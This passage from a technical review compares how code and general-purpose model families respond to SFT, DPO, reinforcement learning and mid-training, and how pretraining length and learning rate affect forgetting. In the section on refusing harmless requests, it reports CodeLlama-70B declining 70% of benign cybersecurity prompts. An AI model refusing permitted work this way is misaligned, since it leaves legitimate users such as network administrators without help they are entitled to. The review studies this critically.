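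The improvement that Weyssow and colleagues report on CODAL-Bench should also be discounted somewhat, because GPT-3.5 both rated their training pairs and graded the finished model. In GPT-3.5's grading, SFT alone raised the rating by 0.51 and DPO alone by 1.15. In the grading by GPT-4, which had written the SFT answers, SFT raised it by 1.12 and DPO by 0.36, and adding DPO after SFT raised it by only another 0.01. Each judge's ratings rose more from the stage it had helped to supply. Both still rated the fully trained model more than a point above the original, so the model did learn from the training.

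GPT-3.5 may also be a poor judge of what Sivapiran and Uddin trained the models to do. Weyssow and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate HumanEval solutions for correctness and usefulness. GPT-4 rated solutions that passed the tests clearly higher than those that failed, while GPT-3.5 rated the two groups almost the same. If the quality pairs in the ten-model study differed mainly in whether the code passed, the models were trained on a difference that GPT-3.5's ratings barely reflect. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained more than a point from the same kind of pairs, so the pairs must also have differed in some way that GPT-3.5 could detect.

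### Gains and losses on other code models

Miao and colleagues applied DPO to two instruction-tuned code models besides CodeLlama. They gathered problems and tests from programming sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces, had each model write eight answers per problem, and paired a random passing answer with a random failing one. After DPO, CodeQwen1.5 7B solved 144 HumanEval problems, up from 136, and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved 129, up from 126. Scores on MBPP and the stricter versions of both benchmarks also rose, so all twelve scores across the three models improved. A gain of a few problems on any one test could be luck, and the twelve results are not fully independent because the stricter versions reuse the same problems. Still, if code models were generally prone to degrade under DPO, at least one score should have fallen.

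Training on only the passing answers worked much less well than DPO. It lowered nine of the twelve scores, left two unchanged and raised one, although Miao and colleagues describe it as a smaller improvement. This strengthens the case against the SFT stage in the ten-model study. An instruction-tuned code model seems to gain little from imitating its own correct answers and may get worse, but the same answers are useful when DPO contrasts them with failures.

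Miao and colleagues also ran a small version of the data swap that Sivapiran and Uddin left for future work, training CodeQwen1.5 on DeepSeek-Coder's pairs and DeepSeek-Coder on CodeQwen1.5's. CodeQwen1.5 still improved on all four tests, though by less than with its own pairs. DeepSeek-Coder ended below its starting score on three of the four, even though the pairs came from the stronger model. They conclude that training on another model's answers can be harmful, and cite the CodeUltraFeedback pairs as an example of this practice. But those pairs, drawn from 14 models, improved CodeLlama. The effect may depend on how far the borrowed answers are from what the model would write itself, which neither group measured.

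Meta's own instruction tuning allows a longer comparison, because Rozière and colleagues applied much the same recipe to code models of four sizes. They combined Llama 2's helpfulness and safety data with the self-generated coding examples. They also included ordinary code (6% of the training) and ordinary text (2%) to keep the models from losing their earlier skills.

| Code Llama size | HumanEval, base | HumanEval, instruction-tuned | Average over six other languages, base | Average over six other languages, instruction-tuned |
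|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.5% | 34.8% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| 13B | 36.0% | 42.7% | 30.6% | 32.0% |
| 34B | 48.8% | 41.5% | 36.4% | 36.1% |
| 70B | 53.0% | 67.8% | 45.3% | 45.9% |

The 34B model solved 12 fewer HumanEval problems after instruction tuning, the largest loss in the ten-model study. Size can't be the reason, since the 70B model gained the most. The 70B model started from a version with extra Python training that scored 57.3%, so its gain from instruction tuning was about 10 points. The 34B model kept most of its general coding skill. Its average over versions of HumanEval in six other languages hardly changed, and its MBPP score rose by two points. Its pass@10 on HumanEval also stayed level, at 76.8% before tuning and 77.2% after. The model could still find correct solutions within ten attempts, but was less likely to give one as its single best guess.

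Different instruction data improved a code model of the same size. Rozière and colleagues fine-tuned the Python version of the 34B model on 15,000 machine-written instructions, and its HumanEval score rose from 53.7% to 62.2%. The Python version is a different starting point, but it had been trained on even more code and still improved, which suggests that the instruction data caused the earlier loss.

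Rozière and colleagues also checked whether the code models had become less helpful in general conversation than Llama 2-Chat, Meta's general-purpose assistant, and found that they had not. They scored the models with Llama 2's reward model. The same kind of reward model had selected many of the answers in the training data, so the test favors any model that learned to imitate those answers, and they advise taking the result "with a grain of salt". Still, it shows that after training on 500 billion tokens of mostly code, a model can learn from alignment data collected for its general-purpose predecessor.

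### Refusing harmless requests

The best evidence that alignment can go badly wrong in a code model comes from refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, not from coding accuracy. In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) wrote borderline prompts about cybersecurity, many on defensive work, that could look suspicious but show no malicious intent. For example, a request to scan a network for open ports may come from an attacker or from the network's administrator. The paper measures each model's false refusal rate, which is the share of these harmless prompts that the model declines.

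CodeLlama-70B refused 70% of the harmless requests. Several other models refused fewer than 15% while still rejecting most requests for help with real attacks. A model that refuses harmless requests as often as CodeLlama-70B is close to useless to a programmer who works on security, however good its code is.

Bhatt and colleagues found that CodeLlama models generally complied with harmful requests more often than general-purpose models did, perhaps because they were better able to carry them out. The 70B model was the exception, with a refusal rate for harmful requests close to that of the best models. It seems to have learned to refuse cybersecurity requests as a class, but since the rest of the family had the opposite problem, this is weak evidence that code models in general take safety training badly. Bhatt and colleagues think direct refusals of technical prompts are unlikely without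 specific safety training, so the behavior probably comes from what Meta did after pretraining. They didn't test a general-purpose model trained on the same safety data, which would be necessary to tell whether code pretraining contributed.

Coding benchmarks would have missed the problem. The 70B instruction-tuned model has the highest HumanEval score in its family, 67.8%, because tasks such as adding up the odd numbers in a list don't look like attacks. Some newer evaluations could miss it too. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of malicious coding prompts, credits Bhatt and colleagues with formalising the tradeoff between safety and usefulness that later collections adopted. Its main example is MOCHA, which pairs its malicious prompts with the stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP. This can show whether safety training has damaged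 a model's coding, but a model with CodeLlama-70B's fault could pass both the malicious prompts and the coding tests.

### Filling in missing code

Code models can often complete a line in the middle of a file, as programmers' editors require, using the code after the gap as well as the code before it. General-purpose models lack this skill, and alignment could plausibly erode it. Ordinary pretraining doesn't teach it, because the model only predicts what comes next. Rozière and colleagues taught it by cutting documents into a beginning, a middle and an end, moving the middle to the end, and marking each part with a special token. They did this to 90% of eligible documents when training the 7B, 13B and 70B models. This training lowered the 7B model's scores on HumanEval and MBPP by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

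SFT and DPO use requests followed by complete answers, so the model gets no practice at filling gaps in code. It could lose this skill for the same reason that models forget others, even while its HumanEval scores rise. Rozière and colleagues list the 7B, 13B and 70B instruction-tuned models as able to fill gaps, but their comparison in Python, Java and JavaScript covers the base models. The other three groups that trained CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and the Qwen models tested only complete answers to requests. Anyone aligning a model for use in an editor could reasonably worry about this loss, but none of these experiments can confirm it or rule it out.

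Such a test would need to present the code in the same order before and after alignment, because the order affects a model's score. The 7B base model exactly reproduced 67.6% of missing Python lines when the code before the gap came first, and 72.7% when the code after it came first. If the order changed between tests, that five-point difference could hide a moderate loss or create the appearance of one.

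### Code models and general-purpose models under one recipe

Showing that code models are more prone to degradation would require aligning code and general-purpose models in the same way and finding that the code models do worse. The ten-model study includes both kinds, and its correctness results suggest the opposite. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only general-purpose model among the five instruction-tuned ones, finished with a lower correctness score than it started with in 22 of 24 cases. Across the four code models, fewer than half of the scores fell, though the number ranged from 7 of 24 for Qwen2.5-Coder to 16 of 24 for CodeLlama.

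Sivapiran and Uddin recommend choosing code-specialised models over general-purpose ones for alignment, because the code base models' CODAL-Bench ratings improved and those of the Llama-3-8B base model didn't. This evidence is weak, since the judge could apparently grade little of the Llama base model's output. Llama is also the only general-purpose family in the comparison, so the results can't show whether general-purpose models as a class are more or less prone to degradation than code models.

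The distinction between code models and general-purpose models is loose. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, classed as general-purpose, was already much better at programming than CodeLlama-7b-Instruct before any further training. Developers now routinely include large amounts of code in general training, as Ettinger and colleagues did in the mid-training of Olmo 3. All the code models in these experiments date from 2023 or 2024, so their results are weak evidence of how a current coding model would respond.

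The results for those older models are not good evidence that code pretraining causes degradation. The most dramatic failure, CodeLlama's on CODAL-Bench, is measured from a starting score that is probably wrong. The 34B model's loss on HumanEval and the 70B model's refusals look genuine, but the alignment data is a more likely cause of both than code pretraining.

Meta's models would allow a much better test. Code Llama 7B is Llama 2 7B with more training, mostly on code, and nearly the same architecture. Rozière and colleagues also trained a third 7B model of the same design from scratch on the code-heavy mix. Training all three on the same SFT and DPO data, over a range of learning rates, would show whether code in pretraining changes the response to alignment. Their coding scores would differ at the start, so the comparison should also include a skill on which they start out roughly equal.

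## Model families compared under reinforcement learning

Most of the code models discussed so far learned through SFT and DPO. Model families also respond differently to RLVR, and researchers have studied these differences more closely, mainly in mathematics, where a program can check a final answer against the known one. They usually contrast Alibaba's Qwen models, which often improve a great deal, with Meta's Llama models, which often improve little. Part of this gap comes from recipes and tests that suit Qwen, but experiments that gave Llama extra training before reinforcement learning show that the base model also matters.

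### Size

Researchers first noticed a difference by model size. In 2021, Google's FLAN paper reported that instruction tuning made large models better at types of task they had not been trained on, but made small models worse at them.

Small size alone no longer seems enough to make alignment harmful. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to ten base models, including general-purpose Qwen2.5 models of five sizes from 0.5B to 32B. The 0.5B model gained the least of the ten, but its average over six mathematics benchmarks still rose from 12.1% to 20.9%. Above that size, larger models didn't reliably gain more. The 1.5B model gained 17.6 points and the 32B model 16.0.

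These results don't refute FLAN, which tested transfer to new kinds of task after SFT, whereas Zeng and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested mostly on mathematics. Pretraining has also changed. Zeng and colleagues note that Qwen2.5's pretraining used a lot of synthetic data and that its base models can already follow instructions. A small model of this kind probably has less to learn during alignment than one did in 2021.

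### Llama and Qwen on the same problems

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) trained two base models of the same size, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, with identical GRPO settings on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Each model generated 16 answers per problem, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer, and its scores rose on both easy and hard benchmarks. Llama's answers soon reached the token limit, typically giving a final answer before any reasoning and then repeating text until they were cut off. Llama improved slightly on some benchmarks but got worse on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

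Two details of the experiment may make Llama look worse than it was. Wang and colleagues gave the base models solved examples in the prompt but tested the trained models without any. Llama's base model scored 30.5% on GSM8K with eight such examples, so a lower score after training doesn't necessarily mean it lost skill. The training problems may also have been too hard for it. They come from levels 3 to 5 of the five levels in the MATH dataset, a selection that Wang and colleagues call moderately difficult but Zeng and colleagues class as hard.

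Llama also fell behind on a task that needs little mathematical knowledge. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) trained the same two models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished with a score of about 60%, and Llama with about 30%.

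Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to habits Qwen had before training. They used another language model to count how often each model checked its work, abandoned a failing approach (backtracking), set subgoals, or worked backward from the target. Qwen2.5-3B did all four more often than both Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B, the latter more than 20 times its size. Because RLVR trains a model only on its own attempts, a model that hardly ever checks its work gets few chances to be rewarded for checking.

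### Ten base models and an adjusted recipe

Zeng and colleagues trained ten models with reinforcement learning, and all ten improved. They used the same training settings for every model but made allowances for weaker ones. They gave simpler prompts to models that followed instructions poorly, chose problems that each model could handle, and gave a reward of 1 for any correct answer, whatever its format.

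| Base model | GSM8K, before and after | MATH-500, before and after | Average of six benchmarks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.2%, 75.0% | 4.2%, 15.8% | 5.3%, 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7%, 79.2% | 13.6%, 23.0% | 10.6%, 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 28.4%, 78.5% | 19.4%, 39.6% | 11.3%, 29.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.6%, 92.0% | 43.6%, 70.6% | 27.6%, 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.7%, 49.5% | 15.8%, 34.4% | 12.1%, 20.9% |
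| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.7%, 74.4% | 29.6%, 59.0% | 18.5%, 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2%, 91.7% | 64.6%, 78.2% | 40.3%, 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.5%, 90.2% | 63.6%, 80.2% | 37.2%, 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.6%, 94.4% | 65.4%, 80.2% | 43.2%, 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.9%, 95.9% | 68.6%, 82.4% | 45.9%, 61.9% |

With a suitable recipe, Llama-3.1-8B doesn't collapse under reinforcement learning, but it remains much weaker than Qwen2.5-7B at hard problems. Their average gains were fairly close, at 11.4 points for Llama and 14.9 for Qwen, but more than half of Llama's gain came from GSM8K, where Qwen had little room to improve. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Llama ended at 23.0%, far below where Qwen started.

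Zeng and colleagues then removed the allowances one at a time. In one test, they gave a reward of −1 to any answer that wasn't in the required box. Llama-3.1-8B's answers quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B, which could already use the box, did well at first but got worse later in training.

Problem difficulty had opposite effects on two models of similar size. Mistral-7B did worse as the problems got harder, and its training collapsed on levels 3 to 5 of MATH. Qwen2.5-7B did best on those hard problems and worst on the easy ones. An experiment that gives both models the same problems therefore has to favor one of them, which is a reason to discount Llama's failure on the hard set in *OctoThinker*.

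The ten models also complicate the explanation based on habits. Mistral-Small-24B almost never checked its work or backtracked before training, but did so in about half of its answers afterward. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B also checked their work three or four times as often after training. A low starting rate evidently doesn't prevent improvement, although these models are all larger than the 3B Llama in the Countdown experiment. Mistral-7B never acquired the habits. Its average score still more than tripled, but Zeng and colleagues found incoherent text in a mixture of languages in its answers.

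SFT before reinforcement learning didn't help Mistral-Small-24B. Zeng and colleagues trained the model on about 15,000 short worked solutions for 100 or 500 steps, then applied the usual reinforcement learning. These versions scored higher at the start of reinforcement learning than the base model without SFT, but lower by the end, and 500 steps of SFT did more harm than 100.

### Random rewards

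Model families respond differently to random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that were as likely to follow a wrong answer as a right one. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, the model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with genuine rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards.

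Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something Qwen already had or from the training procedure. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a feature of GRPO that stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set ratio. They argue that with random rewards, clipping reinforces whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen tends to reason about mathematics in a style resembling program code, which gives it correct answers more often.

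Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Checking the Checkers* also reports that only correct rewards produced stable gains on a benchmark without leaked problems, and that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5-Math was released.

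*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends the random-reward results against this objection by arguing that none of the datasets used for the reinforcement learning appear among the sources Qwen's developers list for Qwen2.5-Math. This doesn't address the main worry, which is about the test problems, and the list may be incomplete. The paper's more useful argument is that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, meaning how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. That could raise the score of any model whose most likely answers are already good, and *Checking the Checkers* notes a report of such gains in models outside the Qwen family. That review considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

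Some of the apparent difference between families comes from comparing base models with instruction-tuned ones. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for Llama or harmed it. However, the Qwen model was a base model, while the Llama model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was instruction-tuned. The instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model gained very little, but it kept its score while Llama's eventually fell, so a smaller difference between the families remained.

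Qwen's starting score was probably too low, like CodeLlama's in the ten-model alignment study. *Reasoning or Memorization* shows that Qwen's base models did substantially worse when the researchers wrapped the questions in the official chat template's markers. A base model can get used to the template during training whether or not the rewards make sense.

Leaked test problems could also have inflated Qwen's gains on MATH-500 in *OctoThinker* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*. But leakage can't explain why Llama's answers turned into repetition, or the Countdown result, since remembering competition problems doesn't help in that game.

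### Training the base model further

Qwen and Llama, like the families in the ten-model alignment study, differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to identify the cause. An experiment that changes one thing about a single model can support a causal claim. Some researchers do this by pretraining small models from scratch, while others train a released model further before applying reinforcement learning.

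Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's original result. To test whether longer answers alone explained the gain, they also fine-tuned Llama on solutions with the reasoning left blank or replaced by filler of the same length. In both cases it finished at about 30 to 35%, close to its score after reinforcement learning alone. Solutions that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

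This is good evidence that Llama lacked some working habits, at least for this game, but it is less certain which ones. All five sets that displayed habits included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether checking alone would have been enough.

A second experiment used web text instead of Countdown solutions. Gandhi and colleagues sorted mathematical documents by whether they contained the four habits, then had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups as questions followed by reasoning and an answer. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens. Llama matched Qwen at Countdown after training on the set with the habits, but improved little after training on the other. Because the two sets had the same size and format, this test is better controlled than any comparison of model families. The sets may still have differed in subject or difficulty, since a document in which someone checks a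 result is more likely to contain a hard problem.

Mid-training can also change how a model responds to random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so neither better answers nor luckier rewards can explain why their outcomes differed. The checkpoints also share an architecture and a tokeniser, so the most likely cause is the extra 5 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the total.

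### Mid-training Llama for mathematics

Wang and colleagues tried to remove Llama's disadvantage across mathematics, which took far more data. They first mid-trained Llama-3.2-3B on 20 billion tokens per run, changing one ingredient each time, and then applied the same reinforcement learning.

The choice of mathematical web pages mattered most. Llama improved greatly under reinforcement learning after mid-training on MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of web pages about mathematics. After mid-training on the same amount of text from another collection, FineMath-4plus, it improved little and went back to repeating itself. Extra training on mathematics is therefore not enough by itself.

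When short worked answers made up a tenth of the mix, they helped only once Wang and colleagues also included 1% instruction data. Long worked answers, in which the writer reflects and backtracks, helped more but made the reinforcement learning unstable, with sudden falls in score and sharp rises in length. The researchers stabilised it by changing the prompt and raising the length limit in steps, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192.

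The final version, OctoThinker, went through 200 billion tokens of mid-training, mostly on mathematical web text, then another 20 billion at a falling learning rate. In this last stage, Wang and colleagues trained three variants, using long worked answers, short ones, or both. After reinforcement learning, the 3B variant trained on long answers performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. The other two scored slightly lower, particularly on the harder benchmarks.

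Before reinforcement learning, the long-answer version had the lowest average of the three on the four main benchmarks (23.5%, against 27.3% for the mixed version and 25.5% for the short-answer version). Longer mid-training also improved results after reinforcement learning, even when it barely changed the scores beforehand. A base model's benchmark score is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will improve with reinforcement learning.

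Llama matched Qwen on mathematics tests, but some of the worked answers in the last stage of mid-training came from collections built around two such tests, GSM8K and MATH. Wang and colleagues found that mid-training worked better when its questions resembled the tests. They also made an 8B version but applied reinforcement learning only to the 1B and 3B models, so it isn't known whether the larger one would catch up with Qwen. Mid-training on 220 billion tokens made up for Llama's disadvantage, but this doesn't prove that a lack of such text caused it. Gandhi and colleagues closed the gap on the game Countdown with about 26,000 times less data, perhaps because Countdown requires only reasoning habits, while competition mathematics also requires knowledge.

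### A remedy that harmed Qwen

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes another form of mid-training, developed mainly on Llama-3-8B. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, inserted passages of reasoning into web text and mathematical documents, and Llama learned to reproduce the resulting text through SFT. In a later reinforcement learning stage, Llama wrote its own reasoning before predicting how a document would continue, and received a reward when gpt-oss-120b judged the prediction close enough to the original. Tan and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen3-8B. The table shows the scores before any reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

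| Mid-training | Llama-3-8B: GSM8K | Llama-3-8B: MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B: GSM8K | Qwen3-8B: MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 1.1% | 90.7% | 74.9% |
| SFT on the original text | 15.6% | 8.2% | 82.2% | 62.1% |
| SFT on the text with added reasoning | 40.8% | 24.3% | 63.9% | 57.3% |
| The same SFT, then reinforcement learning | 67.0% | 40.2% | 89.1% | 74.6% |

The added reasoning helped Llama far more than the original text did, but it hurt Qwen more on these two benchmarks. Reinforcement learning then returned Qwen almost exactly to its starting scores. On the other three benchmarks, Qwen finished about where it started on two and improved from 38.8% to 42.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

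Tan and colleagues call the losses surprising and don't explain them. Qwen3-8B may have already learned from better material, so that training on this text made its output worse. Tan and colleagues chose Llama-3-8B because it had not gone through mid-training. The learning rate may also have been high enough to erase some of what Qwen3-8B had already learned.

After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, Tan and colleagues' Llama averaged 38.4% across the five benchmarks with the full method and 12.0% without mid-training. The 12.0% is a weak baseline. On GSM8K, their Llama scored only 21.7% without mid-training and 79.3% with the full method, while Zeng and colleagues got Llama-3.1-8B to 79.2%. The full method did clearly better on MATH-500, scoring 46.1% against the 23.0% that Zeng and colleagues reported. The two groups may have used slightly different versions of Llama, and their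 training problems differed, but better reinforcement learning could evidently have produced some of the gain from mid-training.

### Mid-training for coding agents

Mid-training has since spread to agents, models that edit files and run commands over many steps. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) describe an NVIDIA recipe built mostly from code repositories, proposed changes to them and discussions of those changes, with a smaller share of recorded agent sessions. They applied it to two of the company's Nemotron models, then gave the mid-trained and original versions identical SFT.

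The smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, improved on every benchmark after 500 billion tokens of mid-training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which asks a model to fix real software problems in several programming languages, its score rose from 55.8% to 62.8%. The larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, was mid-trained on 280 billion tokens of the same mix. It improved on the hardest benchmark, DeepSWE, from 11.7% to 15.7%, but lost 1.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 2.1 on SWE-bench Pro. Those losses are small enough to be noise, but the larger model did not match the smaller one's seven-point gain on SWE-bench Multilingual.

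Singhal and colleagues also mid-trained the smaller model on 100 billion tokens at each of three learning rates. Its MATH-500 score started at 79.7% and was 78.8% after training at the lowest rate, but 61.7% after training at the highest, which was five times the lowest. The score fell this far even though a fifth of the training mix repeated earlier pretraining data to prevent such losses. The learning rate is therefore a plausible explanation for Qwen3-8B's losses too.

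Researchers ran 20 steps of reinforcement learning on two versions of the smaller model, one with 100 billion tokens of mid-training and one without. On SWE-bench Verified, both versions stayed close to their starting scores, with the mid-trained one about two points ahead. On Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks carried out by typing commands, pass@8 fell from 46.1% to 39.3% for the version without mid-training, while it rose from 44.9% to 46.1% for the mid-trained version.

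The version without mid-training went from 41 solved tasks to 35, while the mid-trained version went from 40 to 41. Each result comes from a single training run, and pass@8 on an earlier edition of the benchmark differed by eight tasks between two mid-trained checkpoints that had no reinforcement learning, so a loss of six could be noise. The rest of the training record weakly supports the difference in scores. The version without mid-training earned slightly lower rewards and broke the required format about ten times as often, though in only 0.34% of its attempts. Singhal and colleagues claim only that the mid-trained model kept its lead when reinforcement learning began, because 20 steps are too few to show whether mid-training increases what a model can gain from reinforcement learning.

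## Experiments that change the pretraining

Mid-training adds to a model's pretraining but leaves the earlier part unchanged. Other experiments change one feature of the pretraining itself and then fine-tune every version the same way. This takes a lot of compute, so most of these experiments use small models, and most apply only SFT. They show that the amount of text, the learning rate, the weight decay and the content of the text all affect the fine-tuned model. A choice that improves the base model can make the fine-tuned model worse.

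### More pretraining, worse results after fine-tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers fine-tuned the checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant. Afterward, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

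The experiment used the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three fine-tuning runs, so a badly chosen rate or one unlucky run probably doesn't explain the degradation. But all the checkpoints came from a single pretraining run, so the point at which OLMo-1B began to degrade, around 2.5 trillion tokens, may not apply to other models.

The harm also depended on the task. When the researchers trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its score on that task, while its scores on some text benchmarks fell.

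A 7B OLMo model showed no overtraining at up to 3 trillion tokens. This is only mildly reassuring, because 3 trillion tokens is about 430 per parameter for a 7B model, whereas the 1B model showed overtraining at about 2,500 per parameter. If the threshold grows in proportion to model size, which is a guess, the 7B model would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion Meta used to pretrain Llama-3-8B.

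### Why the same change to the weights does more damage

Springer and colleagues propose that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. Fine-tuning of the same strength then destroys more of what the model had learned, and beyond some point this extra damage exceeds what the extra pretraining added.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, express the damage as a formula. A model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token. After long pretraining the weights lie near the bottom of a valley in the loss, where the slope is almost zero, so the damage from moving them depends mostly on how steeply the valley curves upward. If fine-tuning changes the weights by d, the loss on pretraining text rises by approximately

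½ d′Hd

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature in every direction, and d′ is d written as a row, which makes the product a single number.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with curvatures of 2 and 50, and fine-tuning moves the first by 0.2 and the second by 0.1. The loss rises by ½ × (2 × 0.2² + 50 × 0.1²), or 0.29. The second weight causes 0.25 of that, although it moved half as far. If longer pretraining doubles the second curvature to 100, the same fine-tuning raises the loss by 0.54. Even if the extra pretraining lowered the base model's loss by 0.10, the fine-tuned model's loss would be 0.15 higher than with the shorter pretraining. Halving both movements would cut the rise in loss to a quarter, but the model might then learn less of the new task.

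Watts and colleagues checked the formula on 60-million-parameter models that they fine-tuned on program code. It usually overestimated the damage. The error was small for models with little pretraining and grew with the amount of pretraining and the fine-tuning learning rate, so the formula is least accurate for the heavily pretrained models it is meant to explain. It works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction. But the central claim held, because curvature in the direction of fine-tuning increased with the number of pretraining tokens. The two papers share several authors, so this is not an independent replication.

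### Small models trained from scratch

Springer and colleagues point out a weakness in their OLMo-1B comparison. The learning rate fell throughout pretraining, so later checkpoints had trained on more text but also at lower rates. To separate the two effects, they pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

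The researchers first added random noise to the pretrained models' weights, without any fine-tuning. The same amount of noise did more harm to models with longer pretraining, as measured by perplexity (lower is better). With enough noise, perplexity first improved as pretraining got longer and then worsened, and stronger noise made the turning point come earlier. Because this test used no alignment data, the sensitivity can't come from a conflict with a particular alignment dataset.

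Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. When the researchers chose the best rate for each model, longer pretraining still led to more forgetting of web text after fine-tuning on Python code or school mathematics, but it didn't make the models worse at the code or mathematics itself. It reduced performance on the trained task for only two of the classification datasets. For a developer aligning a code model, overtraining therefore threatens the model's other skills more than its coding.

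That may be why the ten-model alignment study, which tested only code, shows no obvious sign of it in the Llama-3-8B base model, even though that model had far more pretraining than the models in these experiments.

Springer and colleagues also proved that overtraining must occur in a much simpler network with two layers and no nonlinear steps. Such a network learns the features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² of error, but later noise can then disturb that feature, which adds cσ of error, where c grows with the amount of noise. The error after noise therefore changes by (c − σ)σ. With c at 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the error by 3, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Late in training, only weak features remain to be learned, so learning each one raises the error after noise.

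A similar result can be proved for fine-tuning when the new task differs enough from pretraining. Penalising large changes to the weights delays the damage but somewhat reduces performance on the new task. The proof shows that the explanation is coherent, but real language models are far more complicated, so the explanation may not account for OLMo-1B.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) measures how far apart fine-tuning runs end up after a small disturbance to one of them. Longer pretraining made small vision models more stable, but it could make OLMo less stable when the fine-tuning data was GSM8K. This supports the idea that heavily pretrained language models are more fragile, though divergence between runs is not the same as forgetting.

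### The learning rate at the end of pretraining

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, also found that later checkpoints forget more, but they attribute this largely to the falling learning rate. They argue that lowering the rate lets the model settle into a narrower, more sharply curved valley, where later changes do more damage. Along a single direction with curvature λ, one step of simple gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies the distance to the lowest point by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is greater than 2, the step overshoots and lands farther away than it started. A rate of 0.1 therefore keeps the model out of valleys with a curvature above 20, while a rate of 0.01 allows curvatures up to 200.

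Developers train language models with more elaborate optimisers and random batches of text, and Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive proof that the same limit applies to them. They looked for it in SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. They estimated sharpness, their term for high curvature, by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Sharpness changed little while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate dropped. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

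If the number of tokens were the only cause, forgetting should have grown throughout the phase when the learning rate was constant. Rofin and colleagues call their evidence correlational. The data may also contribute to the change, because developers often switch to selected data while they lower the learning rate.

The final learning rate can't fully explain the difference either. Springer and colleagues' small models all ended pretraining at a learning rate of zero, yet those with more pretraining were more sensitive. The two accounts may be compatible, because a longer run also spends more steps at low rates, which gives the curvature more time to rise.

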